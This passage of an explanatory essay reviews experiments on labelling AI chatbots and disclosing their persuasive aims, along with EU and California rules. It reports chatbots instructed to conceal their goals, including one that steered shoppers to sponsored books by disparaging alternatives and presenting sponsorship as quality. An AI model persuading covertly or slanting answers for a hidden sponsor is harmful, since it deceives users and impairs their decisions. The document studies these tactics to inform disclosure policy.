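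In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This gave no detectable extra protection, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested their longer card only as a whole, so most of its effect could have come from the plain statement that the chatbot would try to change people's minds.

Both studies tested warnings in a single conversation that people had agreed to have. A notice on every chatbot could become as easy to ignore as a cookie banner. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose issues on which AI had already proved persuasive, and tested only one model with one prompt.

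### The cost to the sponsor

People who saw the longer card also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, by about a third of a point on seven-point scales. The AI label alone had no such effect.

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* found a similar drawback when people only read about the outreach. In the study, 1,800 people in each of the United States and Britain judged political outreach that aimed either to inform or to persuade, and came from either a human or an AI. They found openly persuasive outreach less acceptable, and it did more damage to their trust in the organisation behind it. Using an AI instead of a human also reduced trust. In Britain, people were less willing to take part in a conversation if its purpose was to persuade them, an effect that experiments with paid participants would largely miss.

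A campaign therefore has good reason to hide its aim even if it admits to using AI. A health agency that is open about its aim may lose some of the trust it will need when it promotes its next vaccine.

### Labels on text, pictures and adverts

AI labels do little to make written messages less persuasive either. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a little-discussed policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Opinions moved by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between the groups. The word "expert" may have made the AI label more flattering than a legally required one would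 be, and the experiment took place in 2024, when public views of AI may have been different.

Labels may matter more for health messages. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, cites a study in which people liked AI-written vaccine messages less when a label attributed them to an AI instead of a body such as the CDC, though this doesn't show that the messages were less persuasive. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly made up for this. Ballot and colleagues likewise found that conversations about COVID-19 conspiracy theories reduced belief less when people knew they were talking to an AI.

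Labels have a clearer effect on pictures than on written arguments. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), 7,579 Americans saw social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. Every label tested made people believe the posts less, although the plain "AI-generated" label barely changed whether they would share them. A fake photograph loses its value as evidence once people know it is AI-generated, whereas the quality of an argument about housing policy doesn't depend on who wrote it.

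Some warnings about persuasion fail too. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up warnings on political adverts that matched the reader's personality. In three studies, the warnings had no meaningful effect on how persuasive people found the adverts. Readers already know that adverts are meant to persuade them, so the pop-up told them little that would make them more suspicious. A warning could have more effect on a chatbot that seems to be simply answering questions, because its users may not realise that it is meant to persuade them.

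### Persuasion that shoppers didn't notice

A notice also had little effect in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, where the chatbot was selling something. In two experiments, 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from an online catalogue, a fifth of which the researchers had randomly designated as "sponsored". When people used a search page that listed sponsored books first, 22.4% chose one, about what chance would produce. When they used a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did. Only 22.3% of the people who used this chatbot noticed any bias.

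Another group saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products. In this group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, which was not significantly lower than in the other group. The two groups took part in separate experiments a few weeks apart, and the true reduction could have been as large as 12 points. Even a 12-point reduction would have removed less than a third of the chatbot's lead over the search page.

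How the chatbot persuaded people may explain why the notice had so little effect. The chatbot praised the sponsored books, but its success was more closely linked to describing the other books flatly or with discouraging caveats. A label on the sponsored book doesn't draw attention to how the others are described. In some conversations, the chatbot presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. People also have few counterarguments ready about a novel they haven't read, but may have several about a tax.

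Hiding the persuasion weakened it more than labelling it did. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its intent, only 14.6% of people noticed any bias, but the share choosing a sponsored book fell to 40.7%. The chatbot had to tone down its sales pitch to avoid suspicion, and lost about half its lead over the search page. Companies that expected auditors or journalists to test their chatbots might have to accept a similar loss. But 40.7% is almost twice the share for the search page, and few people would know why they had chosen the book.

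### What the law covers

The EU has three relevant sets of rules. California has a law on bots that also covers attempts to influence votes.

| Rule | What it requires or bans | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (applies to chatbots from August 2026) | Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | What the AI is trying to achieve, and for whom |
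| EU AI Act, Article 5 (applies from February 2025) | Bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | One-sided but accurate argument, and manipulation whose harm is small or hard to prove |
| EU Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising | Political adverts must be recognisable as such and name their sponsor, with an explanation of any targeting that uses personal data | The instructions behind a chatbot |
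| California's bot law (passed in 2018) | Bans using a bot that hides its artificial identity to deceive people in order to sell something or influence a vote | Bots that admit to being bots |

Under Article 50, a campaign using the British experiment's chatbot in the EU would need at most the AI label, which had no effect on persuasion. The campaign might not even need the label, because almost everyone could tell the chatbot was an AI.

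Article 5 looks more promising, since the chatbot was instructed to hide its goal. But a regulator would have to show that this impaired people's decisions and was likely to cause significant harm. That would be hard to prove when someone's opinion of a policy shifted by 12 points, even if many such shifts changed the result of a vote. The ban is better suited to a chatbot that frightens someone into giving up medical treatment or handing over their savings.

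Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say the political advertising regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots, but they consider it a better model than the Article 50 AI label because it requires disclosing who is behind a message. They would add the chatbot's aim and instructions to that label. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice must assess the risk of harmful manipulation, but the code doesn't require a campaign to tell voters anything.

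California's law would cover a bot that posed as a human neighbour to deceive people about an election, but probably not one that introduced itself as a virtual assistant, as a bot did in Wisconsin's Supreme Court election. The law also concerns automated online accounts, so it may not cover text messages at all. Many other US states regulate AI-generated images, audio or video in election adverts, where labels are more useful, but those laws don't cover a chatbot that argues in text.

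### Would honest persuaders lose as much?

In the British experiment, an automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 claims accurate, so the notice did not work by helping people spot falsehoods. The longer card halved the effect of a one-sided but mostly accurate case, and a health agency's persuasive chatbot would also present that kind of case.

Warning people about an AI can also weaken truthful corrections. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT talked to 2,144 Americans about a misconception they held on economic policy, with instructions to stay truthful. Some first read that the model was biased against their own party. The strongest version of this message reduced the correction's effect by 28%, and the share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. The message accused the chatbot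 of bias, which is different from disclosing its aim. But anyone can make such an accusation, true or not, and a politician could use it to protect a false claim from correction.

Warning people may weaken debunking less. When Costello and colleagues told conspiracy believers that the AI would try to change their minds, its effect did not change significantly. But only 132 people saw the notice, and it could have reduced the effect by anywhere from nothing to about 6 points, which is more than half. The notice was also a single sentence, and the same text assured people that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental", which a campaign's disclosure card would not normally do.

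If debunking really is more resistant to disclosure, this could be because believers have few good counterarguments. Someone who looks for flaws in the case for a tax cut will find some, but may find none in the explanation of why the flag on the moon stood out straight. In that case, disclosure would weaken one-sided arguments more than well-supported ones, making it unusually good at separating harmful uses from beneficial ones. Researchers could test this by showing the same card before chatbots that promote a conspiracy theory and chatbots that debunk it. Orchinik and Rand did not test debunking, and they caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs.

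If telling parents that a chatbot is trying to persuade them halved its effect, there would be no case for using a persuasive chatbot to promote vaccination. GPT-4 Turbo raised parents' intention to vaccinate about as much as the CDC brochure did, so with half the effect it would do worse than the brochure. A similar notice on the brochure would make little difference, because parents already know that it is meant to encourage vaccination.

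A health agency could avoid much of this loss by changing the chatbot's instructions. The card in the British experiment revealed an order to deceive, which an honest agency has no reason to give. Parents would have less to object to if the card showed that the chatbot answers questions about a vaccine from a named set of sources. In the conspiracy experiments, a model told to inform people did as well as one told to persuade them. A duty to publish instructions could therefore encourage honest operators to use chatbots that answer questions, with little harm to public health. But an agency could still choose its sources selectively, and the instructions alone wouldn't reveal that.

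### Operators who won't comply

People who run fake accounts for a foreign government will not add a card explaining their purpose. If voters get used to such cards, they may assume that a chatbot without one is neutral. An operator could also put false information on a card, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. A developer could check the card against the system prompt if the model runs on its own servers, but not if someone has downloaded the model.

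A general warning doesn't depend on the operator's honesty, because a messaging app, a school or an election authority could give it. Orchinik and Rand found that the warning they tested did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI overall. A general warning could reach people targeted by a covert operation, and users of a popular assistant whose owner was secretly slanting its answers. It would also reach people about to talk to an honest debunker.

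The timing and wording of a warning would matter. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that people tend to disregard warnings that interrupt a task, which favours giving the warning before a conversation begins. It also describes five studies in which training helped people recognise emotional manipulation, but did not make them better at telling true from false unless the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. A warning that helped people recognise manipulation and also prompted them to think about accuracy might do less harm to honest persuaders than one that only made people suspicious.
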